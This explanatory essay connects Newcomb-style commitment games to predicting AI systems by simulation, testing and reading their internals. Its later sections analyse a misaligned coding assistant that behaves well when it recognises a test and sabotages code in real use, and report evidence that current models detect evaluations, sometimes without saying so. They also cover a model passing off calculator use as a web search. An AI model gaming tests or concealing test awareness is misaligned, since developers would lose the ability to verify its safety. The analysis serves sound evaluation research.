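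Suppose an observer gives a reward *R* to agents it takes to be inflexible, and an agent that can still deviate gains *d* by doing so. The observer correctly recognises an inflexible agent with probability *a*, and mistakes a flexible agent that will deviate for an inflexible one with probability *f*. The inflexible agent averages a × R and the flexible one averages f × R + d, so being inflexible pays when

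a − f > d/R

In Newcomb's problem, d/R is 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate with both kinds of agent, *f* is 1 − *a*, and the threshold for *a* is the familiar 50.05%.

If agents can't influence the observer's errors, *a* and *f* are fixed, and even a fairly inaccurate observer can make inflexibility worthwhile. But if a flexible agent can learn to look inflexible, *f* depends on how hard it tries. For example, if a predictor judges people by their faces and is right 95% of the time, one-boxers average $950,000 and two-boxers $51,000. A two-boxer who learns to look exactly like a one-boxer averages $951,000, so she would pay almost $900,000 for lessons. As long as few people have taken the lessons, the predictor will still be right close to 95% of the time overall.

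An observer's past accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it will judge agents that have a reason to fool it. A truly inflexible agent can raise *a* by inviting inspection, but *f* stays low only if inflexibility is hard to fake.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can serve as commitments because they are hard to fake. A person who would feel terrible about cheating will keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit them, and someone who flies into a rage when wronged will retaliate even when doing so hurts them more than it helps. Other people can recognize these dispositions through signs that are hard to control or produce on purpose, such as blushing, facial expressions and tone of voice, so honest people can find each other.

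Frank didn't think fakers would disappear, because checking people carefully takes effort. He used the payoffs from Gauthier's example. Suppose that finding a partner who is certain to be another cooperator lowers a cooperator's payoff by 1/6. If she checks, she ends up with 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. If she trusts the first person she meets, she averages 2/3 times the share of cooperators. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when fewer than three-quarters of people are cooperators.

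Above that share, nobody checks, so opportunists do better than cooperators and become more common. Below it, cooperators check and pair off, so opportunists are left with each other and get 1/3 each. The population settles at about three-quarters cooperators. If checking lowered a cooperator's payoff by only 1/60, it would settle at 97.5%, but some opportunists remain as long as checking lowers the payoff at all.

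### When visible dispositions survive

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) treated the subject more generally in *Evolution of Preferences*. In their model, people may want anything, including things that are bad for them. Their preferences determine how they play a game, and their actual payoffs determine how common those preferences become.

If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, a stable population must play an equilibrium of the game with the actual payoffs. A hidden willingness to make sacrifices can't change how others behave, so in a prisoner's dilemma everyone betrays. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give everyone more if they all adopted it. Universal betrayal then can't be stable, because newcomers who cooperated only with each other would do as well as everyone else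 against the existing population and better among themselves.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also considered people who sometimes see the other player's preferences. For outcomes in pure strategies, almost perfect visibility gives largely the same results as perfect visibility, and almost no visibility gives largely the same results as none. An important exception is that an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when preferences are completely hidden may become unstable if there is even a tiny chance of seeing them.

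Gauthier's payoffs show how this can happen in a population of opportunists. Suppose a few newcomers cooperate only with people they recognize as fellow newcomers, and each recognizes another with probability *p*. When two newcomers meet, each gives up 1/3 with probability *p* and receives 2/3 with probability *p*, so each gains p/3 on average. Since they never cooperate with opportunists, they do better than the opportunists whenever *p* is above zero.

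This works because observers in the model either see the truth or, often, see nothing. They are never deceived, so *q* is zero. If opportunists could imitate the newcomers' visible preferences without having them, *q* would be positive, and rare newcomers would do better than opportunists only if *q* were very small. If newcomers make up 1% of the population, *p* must be more than 101 times *q*. Newcomers who recognise each other half the time would then do worse than the opportunists if impostors exploited them one time in two hundred.

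## What changes when others can simulate an AI system before dealing with it?

An observer who judges an agent by its face, its reputation or a noisy report can make mistakes, and impostors can exploit those mistakes. Someone about to deal with an AI system may have better evidence, because the system is a program. If she has a copy, she can simulate the encounter directly by running the copy in the situation she is about to enter and seeing what it does.

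A customer who wants to simulate an AI system before dealing with it has to pay for engineers and computing, so she will do it only when the answer is worth the price. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, pays nothing for its forecast and has no stake in the outcome. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay a fixed cost to learn exactly what the other will do, and then makes the best reply. The other player knows this may happen but can't react to it.

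### Alice and the AI manager

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and make off with all $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

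| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the AI, Bobble, it earns 150 from defecting and only 25 from cooperating. Alice can work this out, so she leaves her money in the bank and both get nothing. Bobble has the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker. It would gain from promising to cooperate if Alice could believe the promise, but it would have no reason to keep its word.

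Suppose Bobble shares the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer 7 to run it in isolation. If she always did this, Bobble would always send a cooperative AI, because Alice would refuse to deal with any other. But then she would already know the result, so she would do better to save the 7 and trust the AI without testing it. Bobble would then do better to send an AI that defects. So in an equilibrium where they do business, neither can be fully predictable.

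Let *d* be the probability that the AI defects. Alice's average payoffs are:

trusting blindly: 25 × (1 − d) − 100 × d = 25 − 125d

simulating: 25 × (1 − d) − 7 = 18 − 25d

Simulating the AI protects Alice's savings, because she walks out if the copy defects. She is willing to either simulate or trust blindly only if both give her the same average payoff, which happens when *d*, the chance that the AI defects, is 7%. Bobble gets 25 from a cooperative AI whether or not Alice simulates it. From a defecting AI, Bobble gets 150 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates it, which also averages 25 if she simulates five times in six.

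Alice then averages 16.25 and Bobble 25, whereas both got nothing before. The AI steals her money about once in 86 deals. This outcome isn't guaranteed. If Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, even simulating it isn't worth the cost, so she leaves without doing so and Bobble has no reason to change its AI.

When simulation costs less, Bobble's AI defects less often, but Alice doesn't simulate more often. Whatever the cost, she has to simulate five times in six to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At a cost of 1, Bobble's AI defects 1% of the time and Alice's average payoff is 23.75. At a cost above 20, she does best to walk out.

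Alice would do better still with an AI that visibly couldn't take the money. She would trust it without paying for a simulation, and each side would get 25. Bobble averages 25 in both cases, so its option to defect gains it nothing but costs Alice 8.75.

### Who gains from simulation?

The trust game is one of a wide class of games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could choose first, in full view of the other. The only obstacle in these games is that the simulator can't trust the other player. Kovařík and colleagues proved that, except in some games with tied payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if simulating takes little enough from the simulator's payoff.

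In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. For example, if one player must guess a number the other has picked, a guesser who can simulate the other player for free will always be right.

The option to simulate can also hurt the player who has it. In this game, Alice can simulate Bob, and her payoff comes first:

| | Bob chooses Left | Bob chooses Right |
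|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice chooses Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, so she chooses Down and gets 2, while he gets 1. But if Bob expects Alice to simulate him, he can choose Right, knowing that she will see this and choose Up. He then gets 2 and she gets 1. If simulation is free, both outcomes are equilibria. If someone paid Alice to simulate, only the one that is worse for her would remain. Alice would be sure of getting 2 if Bob knew that she couldn't simulate him.

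The game of Chicken shows a similar effect. Two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose a program drives one of the cars, and a subsidy makes it worthwhile for the other driver to simulate the program every time. The program's maker can then set it never to swerve, and the other driver will see this and swerve.

Simulation can even harm both sides when one of them needs to keep a secret. Suppose Alice proposes a joint business to Bob. If he accepts, each earns 100, and Bob puts the money in an account with a four-letter password. If Alice guessed the password, she would get 200 and Bob would get −10, but a wrong guess would send her to prison, which she values at −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, she doesn't try. If she could simulate Bob, however, she could learn the password, so Bob would reject the proposal and neither would earn the 100.

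If Alice can simulate Bob cheaply, she can learn the password and take the money. Bob expects this and turns down the business, so both get nothing. Alice misses out on 100 because of an ability she never uses. She would be better off if simulation cost more than 100, because Bob would then know that stealing wasn't worth it to her.

Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game where an intermediate simulation cost gives the best outcome. Bob can choose either a joint business with Alice or a rigged guessing game in which he is almost certain to win 150 from her. Without simulation he would choose the rigged game, so Alice walks out. If simulation is free, Alice can use it to win the rigged game or steal the proceeds of the business, so Bob walks out. At a cost of 101, simulating just to steal isn't worthwhile, but simulating to guard against the rigged game sometimes is. Bob nearly always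 chooses the business, and Alice simulates a quarter of the time. She averages nearly 100 and he averages 75.

Determining whether simulation will help is computationally intractable for arbitrary games, but it is much easier when simulation takes few resources and the payoffs contain no special coincidences.

### A coin toss that the simulator can't see

The discussion so far has assumed that simulating an agent reveals exactly what it will do. But an AI system can use random numbers, and a simulated copy may draw different ones, so the simulator learns only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) calls this mixed-strategy simulation, and calls simulation that reveals the exact action pure-strategy simulation.

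Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between mixed-strategy and pure-strategy simulation. Suppose Bob sends a robot that picks each move with probability one third. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only these probabilities, which don't help her. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns the move and wins every time. If Bob instead picks at random between a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, both kinds of simulation reveal the move, because the robot itself doesn't randomize.

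Their trust game resembles the one with Bobble. Bob's robot asks to borrow $100,000 from Alice. If it cooperates, each side gains 20, and if it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulation costs 2. With pure-strategy simulation, the same reasoning as for Bobble gives an equilibrium in which the robot defects 2% of the time and Alice simulates 80% of the time. Alice gains 17.6 on average and Bob gains 20.

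Mixed-strategy simulation leads somewhere else entirely. Suppose Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it if she simulated it, because on average she would still gain. The same reasoning lets him go further:

| How often the robot cooperates | Alice's average if she trusts it | Bob's average if she trusts it |
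|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% (102/120) | 2 | 32 |
| 83.3% (100/120) | 0 | 33.3 |

At 85%, Alice only just recovers the cost of simulating. But she learns the odds only after spending the 2, so she will then trust any robot that doesn't lose her money on average. Bob can therefore go down to 100/120, which is better for him whether Alice simulates the robot or trusts it blindly. Alice foresees that simulating will cost her 2 and bring her nothing, so she has to choose between blind trust and walking out, as she did without simulation. She walks out, and both get nothing.

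The random-number generator lets the robot defect on a few occasions that no simulation can reveal, which a deterministic robot cannot do. Bob will use this option if he has it, and that loses him the deal. If Alice could verify that the robot had no source of randomness, Bob would average 20 again.

Part of the damage also comes from Alice's own flexibility, since the model assumes that she always makes the best reply to what she has learned. If she could commit to rejecting any robot that didn't always cooperate, Bob would gain nothing from a 99% robot, and they would go back to averaging 17.6 and 20. But she would then have to walk away from a 99% robot that was worth 18.8 to her.

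Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated agent sees the simulator's move before making its own, and never picks a reply when another would be better for both, then mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides. The trust game has this order of moves, since the robot acts only after Alice hands over the money. The robot can punish every move of hers but one, and after that one leave her with no more than she could have secured anyway, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation.

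### When knowing the odds is enough

Mixed-strategy simulation can still help both sides if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can protect her money by registering the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, and the robot can't tell that she has done so:

| | Alice trusts it fully | Alice trusts it partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
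| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

If the robot cooperates with probability *q*, Alice prefers full trust to partial trust when

20q − 100(1 − q) > 10q − 25(1 − q)

which simplifies to *q* > 75/85, or about 88.2%. At that point, both kinds of trust give her an average of 5.9. Bob averages 29.4 if she trusts his robot fully and only 11.8 if she trusts it partially. If he made the robot any less cooperative, she would switch to partial trust, so he stops at 88.2%. In the game without partial trust, Alice had nothing to switch to until the robot became worthless to her.

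Alice now gains enough from a robot like this to make simulation worthwhile. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates, then trusts the first kind of robot fully and refuses to deal with the other. Otherwise she gives partial trust. With a simulation cost of 2, Bob sends the always-defecting robot 8% of the time, and Alice simulates about 31% of the time. She averages 3.4 and Bob averages 17.2. That is better than no deal, but Bob still loses by randomizing in secret, because pure-strategy simulation would have given them 17.6 and 20 in this game too.

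The alternative to full trust has to offer a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Here partial trust risks 25 to gain 10, while full trust risks 100 to gain 20. Lending half the money wouldn't help, because it would risk 50 to gain 10, the same ratio as full trust. Bob must also gain enough from full trust to want to keep it.

Simulation can also help when two sides need to agree on a project as well as trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob gain only if they pick the same project, and without simulation both would stay out. By simulating Bob's robot, Alice can learn which project it has picked, which is useful even if the robot is no more cooperative than it has to be. Kovařík and colleagues show that this can create an equilibrium that is better for both, provided that Alice and Bob prefer different projects and that Bob would lose a lot if Alice walked out after they had agreed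 on one.

Where privacy matters, letting Alice learn only the probabilities of an agent's actions can be better than letting her learn the actions themselves. The paper's example adds a password to the partial-trust game and lets Bob stay out. Pure-strategy simulation would reveal the password and drive him away. If his agent generates the password at random, mixed-strategy simulation shows Alice only that every password is equally likely, so the money is safe and both are better off than with no simulation. A robot that couldn't randomize would lose this protection. Whether Bob should want one that can therefore depends on whether the main problem is Alice's distrust of the robot or his own need for privacy.

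### An AI that recognises the simulation

These models assume that the simulated AI can't tell it is in a simulation, or can't act on that knowledge. They also assume that the copy is exact and that Alice then deals with the same AI. Bobble could break these last two assumptions by sending her fake code or by changing the AI after she tests it. The models can show how much depends on each condition, and the next section considers how far present systems meet them.

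Small random errors do little harm in the game with Bobble. If Alice's simulation gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, the AI would defect 8.6% of the time instead of 7%, and Alice and Bobble would average about 14.3 and 23.9.

An AI that recognises some simulations and behaves well in them does much more harm. Suppose it recognises a fraction *t* of them and never mistakes a real deal for a simulation. Even if Alice simulates every time, a defecting AI passes with probability *t* and earns Bobble an average of 150*t*, while a cooperative AI earns 25. So if the AI recognises more than one simulation in six, Bobble earns more by sending one that defects, however little simulation costs. Alice therefore walks out, and Bobble loses the 25 it would have earned if its AI could not recognise simulations.

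Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, apply similar reasoning to a company that tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times. If it finds no insecure code, it then uses the assistant 10,000 times. Suppose the assistant is misaligned and wants to write insecure code in real use, but gains nothing from doing so in a test. What the tests achieve depends on what it can tell:

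- **It always knows whether it is in a test.** It writes secure code in every test and insecure code afterwards, so the tests reveal nothing about how it will behave.
- **It never knows.** It has to use the same rate of sabotage in both. If it cares only about the amount of insecure code it gets into real use, its best rate is about one task in a thousand. This gives it a 37% chance of passing all the tests, after which it writes about ten insecure programs. The tests usually catch it, and they limit the damage when they don't.
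- **It sometimes sees a clear sign.** If only real tasks contain such signs, the assistant can behave perfectly until it sees one. With 1,000 tests, that is its best plan if more than about one real task in a thousand gives itself away. It then passes every test, and adding more tests makes no difference. If instead tests often give themselves away and real tasks rarely do, the absence of a sign suggests that the task is real. The assistant then risks sabotage when it sees no sign, and a realistic enough test can catch it.

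A few situations that the system can recognise as real can make a large set of tests unreliable. The company has to consider how many real tasks it couldn't have imitated, as well as how realistic its tests are.

### Agents that may themselves be simulations

Not knowing whether they are in a simulation can itself make agents cooperate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma who can watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act.

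A single simulation doesn't help agents cooperate. The simulated agents have no simulation to watch, so any agent that has watched one knows that it is real. Nothing it does now can affect the other agent's choice, so it betrays the other agent.

Suppose the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. At each level, there is a 1% chance that the device won't run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. The agents at the bottom act first. Each level above then watches the one below and acts, up to the real agents, whose choices alone determine the payoffs. An agent can see how many levels are below it, but not whether any are above. However many levels it sees, it has only a 1% chance of being real.

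Both agents can then adopt the rule of cooperating unless they see a betrayal at some level below. In Lewis's version of the game, a real agent gains $1,000 by taking the thousand. If the agent is simulated, the agents above see the betrayal and betray in turn, so the real agent ends up with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. With a 1% chance of being real, the average gain from taking the thousand is $10 and the average loss is about $989,000. With Gauthier's payoffs, where the prizes are closer in size, the rule works as long as the chance of being simulated is at least a half.

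Causal decision theorists can accept this argument, as they can accept Neal's argument about simulating predictors, because a simulated agent's choice affects what the real agents do. Each agent could still betray, but betrayal is a bad bet because the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is strategically equivalent to a repeated game with a 99% chance of another round each time. It therefore shares the weaknesses of repeated games. Constant betrayal is still an equilibrium, and so are some unfair arrangements, such as one in which an agent must let the other exploit it whenever the number of simulations below them is a multiple of ten. Cooperation also fails if the agents know the maximum number of levels. An agent that sees the maximum number below it knows that it is real and betrays. The agents one level down can foresee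 this, so they have no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the bottom.

In some settings, it is easy to make a simulation indistinguishable from reality. Kovarik and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob each want to give money to a charity if the other does too. Each writes a program that takes a list of earlier donations and returns a number between 0 and 100,000. A third person, Cecile, runs the nested simulations and donates the amounts that the top-level programs return. Each program's only input is a list of numbers, and nothing in it shows whether the program is being simulated or run at the top level.

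If Alice and Bob's agents had to make the donations themselves through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues think it plausible that the difficulty of simulating an agent rises sharply as it interacts more with the real world.

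## How well can present AI systems be predicted by those who test, read or copy them?

Alice could forecast what Bobble's AI would do because she had an exact copy of it, ran the copy in the situation she was about to enter, and could rely on it not noticing that it was being tested. Hardly anyone who deals with a real AI system has all three advantages. How close they get depends largely on whether the developer has published the system's *weights*, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds.

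### Who can learn what in advance

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model through an app or a paid connection. To predict either kind of model, a forecaster might query it from outside, run a copy, read its internals (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), or study records of what it has done.

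| Kind of access | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Querying from outside | Anyone | Anyone with an account |
| Running a copy | Anyone with enough hardware | The developer |
| Reading the internals | Anyone who runs a copy | The developer |
| Studying past behaviour | Each operator has the records of its own copies | The developer has most of the records |

Developers can give selected outsiders more access to a closed model, but most people who deal with one have only their own queries and whatever the developer publishes. Open weights may also be less informative than they seem, because an agent's owner may have trained the public model further or given it private instructions. In that case, someone who downloads the public version is studying a different agent.

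### What an exact forecast would take

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random, adds it to the text and starts again. To reproduce a response exactly, a forecaster needs the same weights, input (including any hidden instructions), memory of earlier conversations, tool results and random draws.

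A tester can remove the randomness in how a model picks tokens by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely one. This should make the output repeatable, but often doesn't. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. The responses varied because servers process requests in batches, and the batch slightly affects the arithmetic. When the company used software that gave the same results whatever the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

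Someone who controls the hardware can build a nearly exact predictor of a model's text, at least at temperature zero, but a customer of a commercial service can't, because she doesn't control how requests are batched. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated the same prompts at temperature zero and found that the number of distinct responses was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run gave a new response.

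Newcomb's predictor only has to predict whether the agent takes one box or two, though, not its exact words. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much the hardware and batch size shift the probabilities of individual tokens. The effect was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that is almost certain to refuse a request should therefore refuse it on any machine, while a model that is close to undecided may refuse or comply. Even with a perfect copy of an undecided model, a forecaster can learn only the probability of each choice.

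A tester has to estimate the odds that a model will misbehave from a limited number of runs. A model that misbehaves in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 independent runs without misbehaving, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A thousand clean runs are good evidence that the rate is below about three in a thousand, but they can't show that it is one in a million.

### Forecasts that a developer checked afterwards

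OpenAI has tested its forecasts of model misbehavior against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent conversations between users and an existing model, removed the last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, the researchers made the same count in real conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

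Forecasts made by simulating deployment were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also gave a forecast, the simulation got the direction of the change right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times.

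For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, and it was less accurate in 9 of the 20 categories. It was mostly better where behaviour had changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Someone who predicted that the next reply wouldn't contain calculator hacking would still have been right 99.96% of the time. That is far more accurate than Newcomb's predictor needs to be, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how often calculator hacking will occur.

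Most of the large errors came from the simulated environment. Williams and colleagues showed this by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations after release. The simulated and real rates should have matched, but in several categories they didn't. If the environment had been faithful, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

A realistic environment is hardest to build for agents that use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and websites, and if developers let an unreleased model act on the real ones, it could do the damage they are trying to predict. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses instead. A language model acting as judge was shown a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating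 model the relevant code, examples of past tool calls and read-only access to network services, the judge chose the simulated record 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing. A better judge might still find differences.

These forecasts estimate how often a model misbehaves across many conversations, and OpenAI doesn't expect them to work for anything rarer than one message in 200,000. Outsiders can make similar forecasts from public records, but less accurately. The average error was 2.44-fold using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's own recent data.

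### Asking a model what it would do

Someone who can only send queries might simply ask the model how it would behave. In Newcomb's problem, this would be like a predictor who interviews people before filling the box. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with 12 models and nine existing tests of behaviour, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They compared several kinds of forecast with what the models did, using a correlation, which is 0 if the forecast is no help in telling which situations produce more of the behaviour and 1 if it tracks them perfectly:

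| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own forecast, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own forecast, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's forecast, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's own forecast, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
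| How other models actually behaved in the same situations | 0.53 |

The models' forecasts of their own behavior seem to have reflected some information about how AI assistants behave in general and very little about the models themselves. When a high rate was harmful, the models predicted a rate for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for a generic AI agent. The three largest models in the study were not detectably better at forecasting their own behavior than smaller ones, although the data do not rule out a small advantage.

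The best forecast in the table is made without consulting the model. Like the predictor in MacAskill's example who goes by nationality, it depends on members of the group behaving alike. Its correlation with actual behavior was 0.89 for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, where models are similar. But in two tests of whether agents stick to a policy, where models differ most, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.38, and no other method did better than 0.38.

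Researchers dispute whether models have any private insight into themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict them. Critics replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. Blandfort and Pawar found a different problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training improved the models' forecasts of that behaviour but also changed it, so a model was partly describing how it used to behave.

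### Reading the internals

People who can read a model's internals can check some of its properties without relying on what it says. A common tool is the *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the numbers inside the model. Much of the recent evidence concerns whether the model is in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models, and in each the best probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

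A model's internals can sometimes help predict its behaviour too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. Testers would like to be able to do this with any model, but Hua and colleagues knew there was a difference to find because they had trained it in. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a strategic system might also make its internals less informative, though they think this may be harder than fooling an ordinary test.

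### Testing as a Newcomb-like setting

Testing before release is the nearest real case to Newcomb's problem. The developer tests a copy of the system and releases the system only if the copy behaves well. Release corresponds to the million dollars, and whatever the system could gain by misbehaving afterwards to the thousand.

For the coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests before 10,000 real uses, Kovařík and colleagues begin with a reassuring calculation that they go on to criticise. The company initially thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned. An aligned assistant never writes insecure code, and a misaligned one does so on 1% of tasks at random. The misaligned one then passes all the tests with probability

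0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

After the assistant passes, the odds that it is misaligned are less than 1 in 20,000. If it is misaligned, the company can expect about 100 insecure programs.

The calculation assumes that the assistant misbehaves as often in tests as in real use. If it always recognises a test, the chance that it is misaligned is still 50% after it passes.

Most cases will fall somewhere in between. Suppose a misaligned assistant recognises a fraction *s* of the tests, behaves well in those, and writes insecure code 1% of the time otherwise. It never mistakes real work for a test. Its chance of passing is then

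f = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − s))¹⁰⁰⁰

Say that release is worth *R* to the assistant, and that writing insecure code after release is worth a further *d*. An assistant that can't write insecure code always passes and gets *R*. One that can passes with probability *f*, so it gets *f* × (*R* + *d*) on average. The ability therefore benefits it only if *d*/*R* is greater than (1 − *f*)/*f*.

| Tests it recognises | Chance that a misaligned assistant passes | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | The option pays if d/R is above |
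|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% | 23,000 |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 149 |
| 90% | 37% | 27% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 90% | 48% | 0.1 |
| All | 100% | 50% | 0 |

When the assistant can't recognise tests, it loses far more by having the option to write insecure code than it is ever likely to gain. As it gets better at recognising them, the option gradually becomes worth having. The company can make up for partial recognition by running more tests, but no number of tests will help if the assistant recognises all of them. If it recognises 90%, 10,000 tests give about the same assurance as 1,000 tests that it never recognises.

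A system can behave differently in tests without planning or wanting anything. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wilke and colleagues bred digital organisms and tried to avoid fast replicators by checking replication rates at certain times. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except during the checks.

A misaligned AI can also pass tests without recognising them. Kovařík and colleagues consider a misaligned assistant that can do some harm in a way testers can't distinguish from good work. It would always rather do this than comply fully, even if it had no idea whether it was being tested.

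### Do present models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The scores are approximate, partly because they depend on which model wrote the real conversations. The 12 models tended to rate conversations by Claude models as more like real use than those by other models.

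Some tests are also easier to recognise than others. When asked, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each of several standard tests as tests, often relying on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.1% of the simulated conversations that Williams and colleagues had built from real ones, close to the 5.4% for real conversations.

This may not last. OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at recognising tests, and that a setting which looks realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the tools' responses are inconsistent. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within months Chinese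 models went from recognising almost no tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

Some tests may be impossible to disguise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI models. A model that knows this can reasonably suspect it is being tested when it gets such a task.

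A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Researchers can look for such thoughts in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that its alignment was being tested in 26.8% of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% of cases during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, Anthropic said that they were significantly more frequent in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

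Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks at release, says that the model's awareness of being tested is significant and "not always verbalized". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that in most safety tests, Beam mentioned being tested about as often as it did in real use. As the report notes, a model's silence doesn't show that it is unaware.

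### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The evidence on this question is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) surveys experiments with conflicting results, in which researchers added remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning or removed them. These edits changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment, but had small effects at most in another, which used open-weight models.

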